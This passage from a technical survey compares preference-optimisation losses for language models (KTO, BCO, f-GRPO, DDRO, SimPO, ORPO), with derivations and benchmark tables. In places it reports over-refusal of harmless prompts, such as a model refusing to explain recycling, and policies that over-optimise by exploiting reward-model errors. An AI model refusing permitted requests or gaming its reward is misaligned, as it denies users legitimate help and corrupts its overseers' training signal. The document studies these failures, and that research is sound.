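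Suppose judges mark a response y to a prompt x as good with probability σ(r(x, y) − c(x)), a single-response counterpart of the Bradley–Terry model. A logarithmic loss with an adjustable offset for each prompt then has its minimum at the RLHF optimum for the reward r. The offset has to absorb the partition function, which cancels in DPO.

### Noise and majorities

KTO's lack of an intermediate optimum makes it robust to random labelling errors. If random errors flip a fraction ε of labels, 2q − 1 shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε for every response. The part of the expected loss that depends on the policy shrinks by the same factor, so the optimum does not change for any ε below ½. With a logarithmic loss, by contrast, flipping 20% of labels would lower the target for a response with 90% approval from 2.20 to 1.05.

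Ethayarajh and colleagues give a different argument for robustness, based on the gradient. If a response labelled good has a very negative log-ratio, the label may be wrong. KTO's gradient for such an example is close to zero, whereas DPO gives the greatest weight to the pairs it ranks most wrongly. They acknowledge that KTO may also learn little from examples that are correct but hard to learn, and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data to counter this.

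Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a result about conflicting judges. Suppose 60% of judges prefer y_a to y_b, but the reference policy gives y_a a probability of only 20%. DPO's optimum at β = 1 raises it to 27%, so the policy still favours the minority's choice. Every KTO update raises the probability of y_a relative to y_b. They present this as a better worst case, but the result compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also raises the probability of y_a at first, and stops once the implicit reward matches the 60% preference. KTO would continue until the probability of y_b reached zero. They concede that siding with the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

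Unequal weights λ_D and λ_U move the cutoff away from 50%. KTO raises a response's probability if q exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good responses and set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. The cutoff was then 7% in the reduced data, which corresponds to 43% approval in the original data. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

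### How KTO compares with DPO

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO with one response per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
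| KTO with z_0 = 0 | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO with a linear function in place of σ | 42.0% | 6.1% |

KTO's lead over DPO nearly disappears when log σ replaces σ, which suggests that most of the lead comes from the bounded loss. The linear version pushes every response with constant force, much like the unlikelihood training that made a model repeat "when" in an earlier experiment, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed. KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, scoring 31.2 to DPO's 36.5.

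Human judges also favoured KTO. They compared responses from two Mistral models with reference answers from the OpenAssistant dataset, and preferred the KTO model's response in 72.9% of cases and the DPO model's in 62.1%. There were 214 comparisons for each model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and this difference was not significant.

The Singlish experiments suggest that some of KTO's practical advantage comes from the data it can use. DPO needs pairs of responses, which were available only for unsafe prompts, while KTO could also train on single good responses to harmless prompts. Applied after supervised fine-tuning, DPO produced a model that refused 24.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.0% for KTO. When Lim and colleagues restricted KTO to the unsafe prompts, the model refused 30.6% of harmless prompts.

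### KTO as an estimate of total variation

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, interpret preference losses as estimates of the divergence between two distributions, P for good responses and Q for bad ones. Their argument uses a standard variational formula for f-divergences, the family that includes KL and total variation:

D_f(P‖Q) = max over T of E_P[T(y)] − E_Q[f*(T(y))].

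T is a function that scores responses, and f* is again the convex conjugate of f. Any T gives a lower bound on the divergence, and the best T gives the exact value. Training can therefore estimate the divergence by searching for the T that maximises the right-hand side.

For total variation, which is half the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)|, f*(t) = t and T must lie between −½ and ½. A natural choice is T = σ(u) − ½. With equal total weight on good and bad responses, KTO's loss is

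E_P[1 − σ(u)] + E_Q[σ(u)] = 1 − (E_P[T] − E_Q[T]).

If u can take any value, the lowest possible loss is 1 minus the total variation. The same argument connects BCO to Jensen–Shannon divergence. Haldar and colleagues also propose KLDO, a method based on a variational formula for KL divergence.

Suppose three responses have probabilities P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) among good examples and Q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) among bad ones. The total variation is 0.4, so KTO's loss cannot fall below 0.6. To approach this value, u must go to +∞ for the first response and −∞ for the third, while its value for the second has no effect. BCO's lowest loss is 1.14, which is log 4 minus a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.25. It reaches this value when u = log(P/Q), which is (1.10, 0, −1.61).

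These estimation claims hold only if the data are unlimited, good and bad responses have equal weight, and the policy can produce any implicit reward. Even a tabular policy fails the last condition, because its probabilities must sum to 1. With a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and z_0 = 0, BCO's ideal rewards in the example would require probabilities of 1, 0.33 and 0.07, which add up to 1.4. KTO's best policy under the same settings always gives the first response. Its loss is 0.7, which implies a total variation of 0.3 instead of 0.4. Setting z_0 to that policy's actual KL divergence would reduce the estimate to 0.2.

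Limited data also make the divergence hard to estimate. If each response appears only once, the good and bad samples have no responses in common, so the total variation between them is 1, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite, however similar P and Q are. A meaningful estimate depends on the network giving similar scores to similar responses.

The divergence is also a fixed property of the data. Training only finds a scoring function that separates P from Q, and the scores determine the policy. Training does not push P and Q apart or bring the policy closer to P. Haldar and colleagues call a method alignment-consistent if the trained policy shifts probability towards responses that are more common in P than in Q.

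### Does the choice of divergence matter?

In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) list the ideal implicit reward for several divergences. It is log(P/Q) for Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL, here KL(Q‖P), and log(P/Q) + 1 for KL(P‖Q). Normalising π_ref exp(r/β) to get a policy cancels the extra 1, so all three divergences give the same policy. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, that policy is (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) in the example above. Hellinger distance gives half of log(P/Q), which has the same effect as doubling β. Only total variation and chi-squared lead to a different kind of policy.

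Differences in performance between the first three losses must therefore come from training, limited data or limited networks. Haldar and colleagues introduced KLDO in 2025 and reported that it was competitive on tests of safety and usefulness. They also found that training separates safe from harmful prompts in a model's internal representations, and that greater separation goes with fewer successful attacks. Training data that pair compliance with refusal produced more separation than ordinary preference data.

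The 2026 paper compares more losses on the same kind of data. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models. The total score is the average of a robustness score and a usefulness score.

| Loss | Divergence | Successful attacks on AdvBench, 7B | Total score, 7B | Total score, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | its own | 37.2% | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| KTO | total variation | 21.3% | 47.4 | 35.0 |
| Variational loss | total variation | 11.6% | 58.5 | 45.1 |
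| BCO | Jensen–Shannon | 14.3% | 53.6 | 44.3 |
| Variational loss | Jensen–Shannon | 16.7% | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| Variational loss | KL | 22.1% | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Variational loss | reverse KL | 1.2% | 63.9 | 57.1 |
| Variational loss | chi-squared | 0.0% | 66.1 | 46.9 |

The KL loss does worse than BCO at both sizes, so the results do not support KL as the best divergence for safety. Reverse KL does much better than KL, although the two have the same ideal policy. This is probably because the reverse KL loss, which is E_P[e^(−r)] + E_Q[r] up to a constant, pushes down the log-probability of bad responses with constant force, however unlikely they already are. That should help when the bad responses comply with harmful requests.

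KTO and the variational loss for total variation differ by 11 points on the larger model and 10 on the smaller one. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the variational loss is KTO without z_0. Removing z_0 lowered the scores in Ethayarajh and colleagues' mathematics experiments, so its effect seems to depend on the task or the training settings. Knowing which divergence a loss estimates is not enough to predict how well the loss will work.

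### f-GRPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues left applying KTO to newly generated responses for later work. *f-GRPO & Beyond* applies the divergence approach to such responses. Its method, f-GRPO, builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. f-GRPO treats the above-average responses as samples from P and the below-average ones as samples from Q, then applies one of the variational losses.

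The divergence interpretation is almost uninformative in this case. A response cannot be both above and below average, so P and Q never overlap and their divergence is always at its maximum. The paper's analysis of the optimum is more useful. With a suitable loss and unlimited samples, each round removes all below-average responses and keeps the others in the proportions of the reference policy, whatever the value of β. The responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference policy, so the average reward is 0.7 and the first round changes the probabilities to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is then 1.4, so the second round leaves only the best response, whereas ordinary GRPO keeps some probability on every response.

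Dropping weak responses is desirable if the reward is reliable, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. GRPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on MATH500 from 25.7% to 60.6%, while f-GRPO raised it to between 61.2% and 61.9%, depending on the divergence. On AIME 2024, GRPO scored 8.5%, and five of the six versions of f-GRPO scored lower. Across five tests, two model sizes and three training sets, f-GRPO usually ranked higher than GRPO, but most gains were small.

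If the reward comes from a learned model, the same behaviour encourages the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. In the safety experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 38.2 in total, and f-GRPO scored between 37.0 and 54.6. In one example, a smaller model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. A hybrid loss that gives equal weight to f-GRPO and the offline variational loss scored between 53.3 and 66.3. On the smaller model, the offline losses alone were slightly better overall.

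### Direct density ratio optimisation

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, object that KTO assumes human preferences follow prospect theory. If that assumption is wrong, they argue, KTO is not statistically consistent, so its policy is not guaranteed to approach the right one as the data grow. They make the same objection to DPO's reliance on the Bradley–Terry model.

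The conclusion is right for KTO, but the explanation is doubtful. KTO does not specify how likely a judge is to mark a response good, so it has no label model that could be wrong. It fails to recover approval rates because its absolute-error loss depends only on which side of the cutoff a response falls on and how strongly it is pushed there, and a more accurate psychological model would not change this.

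Their alternative, DDRO, aims for P itself, the distribution of good responses. It assumes that the reference policy wrote all the responses and that judges approve of the same fraction t for every prompt, so that π_ref = tP + (1 − t)Q. Rearranging gives

Q/P = (π_ref/P − t)/(1 − t).

DDRO replaces P on the right-hand side with π_θ and calls the result g_θ. It then fits g_θ to the true ratio Q/P by minimising a Bregman divergence. The version used in the experiments has the logistic loss

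E_P[log(1 + g_θ)] + E_Q[log(1 + 1/g_θ)],

which is lowest when g_θ = Q/P, and therefore when π_θ = P. Unlike BCO's ideal rewards in the earlier example, this solution is always a valid policy, because the assumption about π_ref supplies the missing constant.

The method thus replaces an assumption about judges with one about the data. The new assumption fails if another model wrote the responses, or if some prompts are harder than others and have lower approval rates. Higuchi and Suzuki also add a KL penalty to prevent the model from forgetting earlier training. The penalty moves the optimum away from P unless its weight shrinks to zero.

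Even if every assumption holds, P may not be the best target. If judges approve of a response with probability q, P is proportional to π_ref times q, which is the RLHF optimum for a reward of log q at β = 1. In the example with P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), only one in six judgements of the third response is favourable when good and bad labels are equally common, yet DDRO would give that response 10% of the time, while KTO would never give it. Higuchi and Suzuki report that DDRO matched or outperformed KTO and BCO on several benchmarks, and nearly matched or outperformed DPO on paired data split into single responses.

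## SimPO as maximum entropy reinforcement learning

Unlike KTO, SimPO uses preference pairs but no reference policy. Meng and colleagues chose its loss for practical reasons rather than deriving it from a reinforcement learning problem. Çağatan and Akgün later derived part of the loss by replacing RLHF's KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Their derivation does not produce the target margin or length normalisation, and experiments suggest that length normalisation accounts for much of SimPO's performance.

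### The original motive

DPO's implicit reward compares the trained model with the reference policy, but only the trained model generates responses. A response can therefore have a high implicit reward and still be unlikely. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that, in almost half of the training pairs where the preferred response had the higher implicit reward, it had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. SimPO uses this average as its score, on the grounds that it roughly matches what guides generation.

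SimPO's reward matches generation less closely than this suggests. Some search procedures rank candidates by average log-probability, but Meng and colleagues generated their AlpacaEval 2 responses by random sampling, where the chance of producing a response depends on its total log-probability. In the earlier example of a 100-token winner with a log-probability of −115 and a 50-token loser with −60, SimPO scores the winner higher, but the model is e^55 times as likely to generate the loser.

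Averaging also counteracts a bias against long responses. A loss based on totals must greatly raise the probability of a long preferred response before that response scores higher than a short rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that this overcorrection makes models favour long, repetitive text. They took the target margin from work on classifiers, where a wider gap between classes can improve accuracy on new data. Removing the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%, compared with a standard DPO implementation.

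The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after Meng and colleagues removed each component. The first model is a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters that they fine-tuned themselves, and the second is the publicly released Mistral Instruct.

| Training | Mistral, own fine-tuning | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
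| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Length normalisation matters most, and without it SimPO does worse than DPO. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. Removing length normalisation had a less consistent effect on the length of generated text, making AlpacaEval 2 responses 26% longer for the first model but 6% shorter for the second.

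The margin had a smaller effect. Raising γ increased accuracy at ranking held-out pairs, but win rates rose at first and then fell.

### The derivation

Çağatan and Akgün start from maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being random. They credit Yixin Liu, Pengfei Liu and Arman Cohan with noticing in 2024 that using a response's log-probability as its reward corresponds to this problem. For a single prompt, the policy maximises

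Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π),

where H is the entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. The steps are the same as for DPO. The optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(r(x, y)/α),

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x).

Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the loss

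−log σ(α log π_θ(y_w|x) − α log π_θ(y_l|x)).

With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 1, the optimal policy is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). The values of α log π* are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, which are spaced 1 apart, as the rewards are. DPO's optimum in the same example was (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) because its reference policy favoured the worst response, whereas the entropy bonus does not depend on what the model favoured before training.

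This is DPO's derivation with a uniform reference policy, which makes a KL penalty equivalent to an entropy bonus. (Section 9 treats this as a choice of prior.) DPO's theorems therefore carry over when the set of responses is finite, and Çağatan and Akgün prove the corresponding versions in an appendix.

The loss they derive lacks SimPO's length normalisation and margin, which they add afterwards and describe as "post-hoc empirical modifications". This gap matters because SimPO without length normalisation, the closest version to the derived loss that Meng and colleagues tested, did worse than DPO in their ablations. Contrastive preference optimisation, an earlier method that combines the derived loss with supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses, also did worse than DPO, with win rates of 9.8% and 23.8% on the two Mistral models.

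### Length normalisation

Maximising plain entropy strongly favours long responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many responses of 101 tokens as of 100. If all responses have the same reward, the optimal policy makes them all equally likely, so more than 99.99% of its responses have the maximum permitted length. For the 100-token responses to be as likely in total as the 101-token ones, their rewards must be higher by α log 50,000, or about 10.8α.

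If rewards are bounded and responses have no maximum length, Z(x) is infinite and no optimal policy exists. The theorem that α log π can represent any set of rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, then also fails. DPO avoids this because its reference policy gives long responses such small probabilities that their sum is finite. A length limit restores the maximum entropy derivation, but the optimum still depends heavily on the limit.

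Çağatan and Akgün describe length normalisation as scaling the temperature α with the length of the response. They do not give an objective for which the length-normalised score is the exact solution. The following short calculation, which is not in their paper or in Meng and colleagues', supplies one. Let |y| be the number of tokens in y, and maximise

E[r(y) + (α/|y|)(1 − log π(y))], with y drawn from π.

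Adding a multiplier μ for the constraint Σ π(y) = 1 and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) + (α/|y|)(1 − log π(y)) − α/|y| − μ = 0,

and therefore

r(y) = (α/|y|) log π(y) + μ.

This is SimPO's length-normalised score plus a constant that cancels between two responses. The objective is strictly concave, so the solution is unique. The 1 in the bonus cancels the −α/|y| that comes from differentiating the logarithm. Without the 1, each reward would contain a small extra term, α/|y|. With α = 2, this term would be 0.02 for a 100-token response and 0.04 for a 50-token one.

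The new objective also removes the need for a length limit when rewards are equal. For a vocabulary of size V, the optimal policy gives each response of n tokens a probability of (1/(2V))^n, so half of all responses have one token, a quarter have two, and so on. A reward can easily override this slight preference for short text, because choosing this mixture of lengths over random 100-token responses gains only 1.4α in total. Under plain entropy, each additional token adds 10.8α.

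Length normalisation can thus follow from a reinforcement learning problem, but not from ordinary maximum entropy. The optimum is also far from where training normally ends. With β = 2, a reward gap of 2 requires the average log-probabilities to differ by 1 nat per token, so one of two 100-token responses must be e^100 times as likely as the other. In DPO with β = 0.1, the same reward gap requires the log-ratios to differ by only 20 nats. SimPO's training runs are short and leave the policy fairly close to the starting model, so the optimum provides little information about the policies they produce.

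Zhou and colleagues justify length normalisation differently. They look for the single probability that best represents all the token probabilities in a response, meaning the one that minimises the sum of its KL divergences from them. This is their geometric mean, whose logarithm is the average log-probability. For token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the geometric mean is about 0.45.

This result depends on the choice of divergence. Zhou and colleagues use a version of KL that ignores the probability of not choosing each token. Including that probability would mean averaging the log-odds instead, which gives 0.57. They also show that the Itakura–Saito divergence leads to a correction that adds a multiple of the length to the total log-probability, as a different variant of DPO does. The argument therefore supports several corrections without favouring SimPO's.

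Another problem with substituting the geometric mean for π in DPO's derivation is that the derivation assumes the probabilities of all responses sum to one, whereas their geometric means sum to far more.

### The target margin

With the margin, the probability that y_1 beats y_2 becomes σ(s_1 − s_2 − γ), where s_1 and s_2 are their scores. If γ = 1 and the scores are equal, each response wins with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. The two probabilities add up to 0.54, so the judge must decline to choose in the remaining 46% of cases, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow.

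Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call a margin term like SimPO's a home advantage. In sport, the home team is known before the match, so its advantage raises its own win probability and lowers its opponent's by the same amount. SimPO's margin instead handicaps whichever response turns out to win.

Zhou and colleagues include the missing option in their model of choice with abstention. They prove that the loss stays proper when the choice function is shifted by a constant. The model also requires the two win probabilities to add up to at most one, which they do whenever γ is zero or positive. But the axioms rule out abstaining between two copies of the same response. Two copies have equal scores, so each would have to win half the time rather than 27%. SimPO's margin therefore fits the general formula but violates one of the axioms behind it.

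Preference datasets also contain no record of abstentions. If judges did abstain, the likelihood of each recorded choice would be its win probability divided by the total probability of making a choice. SimPO's loss omits this division, so minimising it is not maximum likelihood estimation even under the abstention model.

The margin also changes the optimum when labels follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With γ = 1, minimising the expected loss on a single pair gives a score gap of 1.65 for a true reward gap of 1, and 2.88 for a true gap of 2. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, no set of scores can match these values for every pair, because the two smaller gaps add up to 3.29 rather than 2.88. The optimum over all three pairs is therefore a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, unlike DPO's tabular optimum.

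If every label favours the same response, SimPO's loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so training does not stop at the "target". The same is true of DPO but not of IPO. SimPO's margin only keeps the gradient strong for longer. At a score gap of 2, the gradient weight is 0.12 without a margin and 0.27 with γ = 1.

### The margin as a hidden reference policy

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, broke more than ten variants of DPO into their components and tested which ones improve performance. They suggest that SimPO's margin is really a reference policy in disguise. Imagine a policy π_γ whose average log-probability per token is higher for the winner than for the loser by the same amount in every pair. Using π_γ as the reference in a length-normalised version of DPO gives exactly SimPO's loss, provided that this amount is γ/β. (Their derivation omits the division by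 β.)

Such a policy can exist if each prompt has one labelled pair, as in many datasets. It can't exist if a prompt has three responses with A preferred to B, B to C and A to C, because all three gaps must be equal, but the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The policy π_γ also has to favour each winner before any training on the labels, so it is very different from an ordinary reference policy, which developers choose without looking at the preferences.

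DPO already has something like a margin for each pair. Its loss is equivalent to comparing β log π_θ for the two responses with a margin of

β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x).

In the example where the reference log-probabilities are −120 for the winner and −55 for the loser, this margin is −6.5 at β = 0.1. DPO therefore adjusts heavily for the winner's length, while SimPO adjusts for length by averaging log-probabilities over tokens and then applies the same positive margin to every pair.

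Meng and colleagues tested whether SimPO's two additions would help DPO, and Zhao and colleagues did the same with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO | DPO with length normalisation | DPO with a margin | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, own fine-tuning | 15.1% | 21.0% | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Mistral Instruct | 26.8% | 21.7% | 23.0% | 32.1% |
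| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 41.9% | 44.3% | 41.7% | 48.4% |

Adding a margin never noticeably improved DPO, which fits the explanation that the reference policy already provides one. Length normalisation helped in two of the three cases. Meng and colleagues attribute its success with the first Mistral model to a strong length bias in the preference data. In the data for Mistral Instruct, preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths. For that model, length-normalised DPO was more than 10 percentage points behind SimPO, so removing the reference policy seems to have its own effect.

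Zhao and colleagues also combined the two kinds of reference, giving the original model a weight of 0.25 and π_γ a weight of 0.75. This raised the win rate of length-normalised DPO on the Llama model from 44.3% to 47.5%. But the mixture's advantage over SimPO disappears when both runs use the same learning-rate warm-up schedule, with SimPO scoring 48.4% and the mixture 48.5%.

### Maximum entropy training online

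If SimPO solves a maximum entropy problem, maximising the same objective with reinforcement learning might also work well. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. They then had GPT-4o mini compare the summaries with human-written ones.

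In the standard runs, the reward was the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. In the maximum entropy runs, it was

r_φ(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x),

with six values of β between 0.01 and 0.5. The bonus is the same as in the length-normalised objective above, apart from the missing 1. Summaries could have at most 53 tokens.

In many runs the policy over-optimised, meaning it exploited errors in the reward model and its summaries got worse. The table summarises the results at each learning rate.

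| Model size | KL penalty, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus, 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | stable | over-optimised | stable | not run |
| 2.8 billion | stable | over-optimised | over-optimised | over-optimised |
| 6.9 billion | stable | over-optimised | stable | not run |

The entropy bonus does not seem to have produced the stable results. At the lower learning rate, the smallest model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with no bonus. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during over-optimised ones.

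KL divergence from the reference model shows a similar contrast. With the KL penalty, the policy moved away from the reference model at first and then drifted only slowly. With the entropy bonus, the divergence of the smallest and largest models grew roughly linearly. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached similar divergences but over-optimised badly, so no single amount of divergence was safe for all sizes.

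Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy. It stayed bounded in the runs with a KL penalty but kept growing in the runs with an entropy bonus, even though the latter used lower learning rates. Reducing the limit on each policy update from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not stop this growth in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Their explanation is that the KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back towards the reference model, while an entropy bonus does not. A rough calculation supports this. The average bonus is 2β for fluent text from a model with an entropy of 2 nats per token, and 10.8β for uniformly random tokens. At β = 0.5, the bonus for random text is 4.4 higher. The experiments scaled rewards by their standard deviation, so the reward model would have to score fluent text more than four standard deviations higher to offset this. The exact maximum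 entropy optimum may therefore be a very bad policy.

At β = 0.01, however, the same advantage is only 0.09 points, so these runs had almost no regularisation. They over-optimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ as well. This suggests the models needed a KL penalty, but not that the entropy bonus caused the failures.

Çağatan and Akgün tested this question more directly by reversing the sign of the bonus to reward low entropy, while keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 1-billion-parameter model then trained stably with β = 0.05 or 0.1, and its win rates at 0.05 were comparable with those under the KL penalty. The sign of the term clearly mattered for this model. But no setting worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Small coefficients stalled its learning and large ones led to over-optimisation, which is puzzling because a stronger penalty on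 entropy should constrain the policy more. The instability in this model therefore cannot be due to the entropy bonus alone.

Each setting was run only once, on one task and one family of models. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that chance could explain why the largest model behaved like the smallest rather than the middle one. The entropy and KL runs also differed in more than the choice of penalty, since only the entropy term was divided by length.

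### Why SimPO works offline

SimPO trains only on the responses in its dataset, so it never rewards the policy for writing random text. Its loss rewards a higher average log-probability for the preferred response than for the rejected one, and both are usually fluent. In some experiments, Meng and colleagues also had the starting model write the responses, which kept the data close to what the policy would produce.

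Çağatan and Akgün doubt that familiar data alone explain SimPO's stability, since other offline methods also over-optimise. They propose that in offline training the reference policy acts mainly as a margin, which SimPO's fixed γ can replace. To support this, they trained Pythia 1B with DPO and plotted log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), which stayed within a fairly narrow range.

The plot shows batch averages, which vary much less than individual pairs. With 64 independent pairs in a batch, the standard deviation of the average is one-eighth of that for a single pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reported a standard deviation of about 47 across individual pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The spread should be smaller for Reddit summaries because they are short, but a narrow range of averages does not show that one constant could replace the reference policy for every pair. The margin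 also cannot be essential to SimPO's stability, since Mistral Instruct lost only 1.2 percentage points when Meng and colleagues set γ to zero.

The evidence for the learning rate is stronger. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on the Reddit data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO. The model over-optimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and more severely at larger margins. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO worked well. Meng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows that model's scores on AlpacaEval 2, on GSM8K's mathematics problems and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

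| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

At the highest learning rate, the model was best at chat but lost much of its mathematical ability. The learning rate thus partly serves the purpose of the penalty weight in RLHF. The effect depends on the model, since Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all its mathematical ability and general knowledge at every learning rate tested.

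Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent offline over-optimisation, and that stability depends jointly on the learning rate, the margin and the model's capacity. These conclusions concern training dynamics, which the maximum entropy derivation does not cover.

### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, also works without a reference policy. Let p(y) be the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a response, so that log p(y) is SimPO's average log-probability. ORPO's loss is

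−log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log(p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))) − log(p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l)))).

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the winner, and the second compares the odds of the two responses.

Zhao and colleagues connect the second term to SimPO through an inequality. The difference in log-odds is at least

(log p(y_w) − log p(y_l)) / (1 − p(y_l)).

Without its weight λ, ORPO's preference term is therefore at most SimPO's loss with no margin and β replaced by 1/(1 − p(y_l)). Zhao and colleagues assume that the winner has the higher average log-probability, but the inequality holds regardless because log-odds are a convex function of log p.

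The bound is tight when the two averages are close. For averages of −1.15 and −1.20, the difference in log-odds is 0.0723 and the lower bound is 0.0716. The equivalent β is 1.43, compared with the 2 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues used in their main SimPO experiments. The equivalent β changes with the policy and would reach 10 if the loser's tokens had an average probability of 0.9.

ORPO's use of odds also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, which Zhou and colleagues obtain by replacing the KL penalty with a divergence based on binary entropy, the entropy of a yes-or-no event. In the version without a reference policy, the bonus is the sum of −π(y) log π(y) − (1 − π(y)) log(1 − π(y)) over all responses, and the implicit reward is the log-odds of π(y). For a complete response, π(y) is so small that its log-odds are practically equal to its log-probability. Using odds instead of probabilities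 matters only after length normalisation, which again does not follow from the derivation.

In practice, the fine-tuning term may matter more than the odds. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for one pass over the data with each method. ORPO won 22.9% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 38.0% for DPO and 48.0% for SimPO. When Meng and colleagues added a fine-tuning term to SimPO, its win rate with the same model fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, but its GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. Fine-tuning on the winners seems to preserve more of the model's earlier abilities but weaken its chat performance.

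## DPO and SimPO read as mutual information objectives

The maximum entropy derivation of SimPO amounts to replacing DPO's reference policy with a uniform distribution. In *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) call the reference distribution a prior and treat it as a free choice. If it is optimised along with the policy, the penalty becomes the mutual information between prompts and responses, so the penalty grows as responses depend more on the prompt. By contrast, other researchers argue that DPO increases a mutual information.

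### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X and a response Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖m), where m(y) = Σ p(x) π(y|x) and both sums run over prompts.

The marginal distribution m gives the frequency of each response across all prompts. If the policy ignores the prompt, π(·|x) equals m for every x, and the mutual information between prompt and response is zero.

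Suppose two prompts are equally common. The policy answers the first with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and does the reverse for the second. Each answer then makes up half of all responses, so the mutual information between prompt and response is KL((0.9, 0.1)‖(0.5, 0.5)), or 0.37 nats. A policy that never mixed up the two answers would reach the maximum, log 2 or 0.69 nats, because the prompt could always be identified from the response.

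### Information as a cost

Tutunov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective but measure divergence from a prior ζ(y) that is the same for every prompt:

E[r(x, y)] − β Σ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖ζ).

They maximise this over both π and ζ. The reward does not depend on ζ, so the best prior is the one that minimises the penalty. For any ζ,

Σ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖ζ) = I(X; Y) + KL(m‖ζ).

The last term is zero only when ζ = m, so the best prior is the marginal distribution and the penalty becomes β I(X; Y). In the example, the prior (0.8, 0.2) gives an average divergence of 0.59, which is the mutual information of 0.37 plus 0.22 from the last term, because this prior differs from m.

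The new objective matches a problem in rate–distortion theory, which studies how much information a channel must carry to keep errors below a given level. The prompt is the channel's input, the response is its output, and a low reward counts as distortion. Tutunov and colleagues attribute this connection to earlier work on reinforcement learning.

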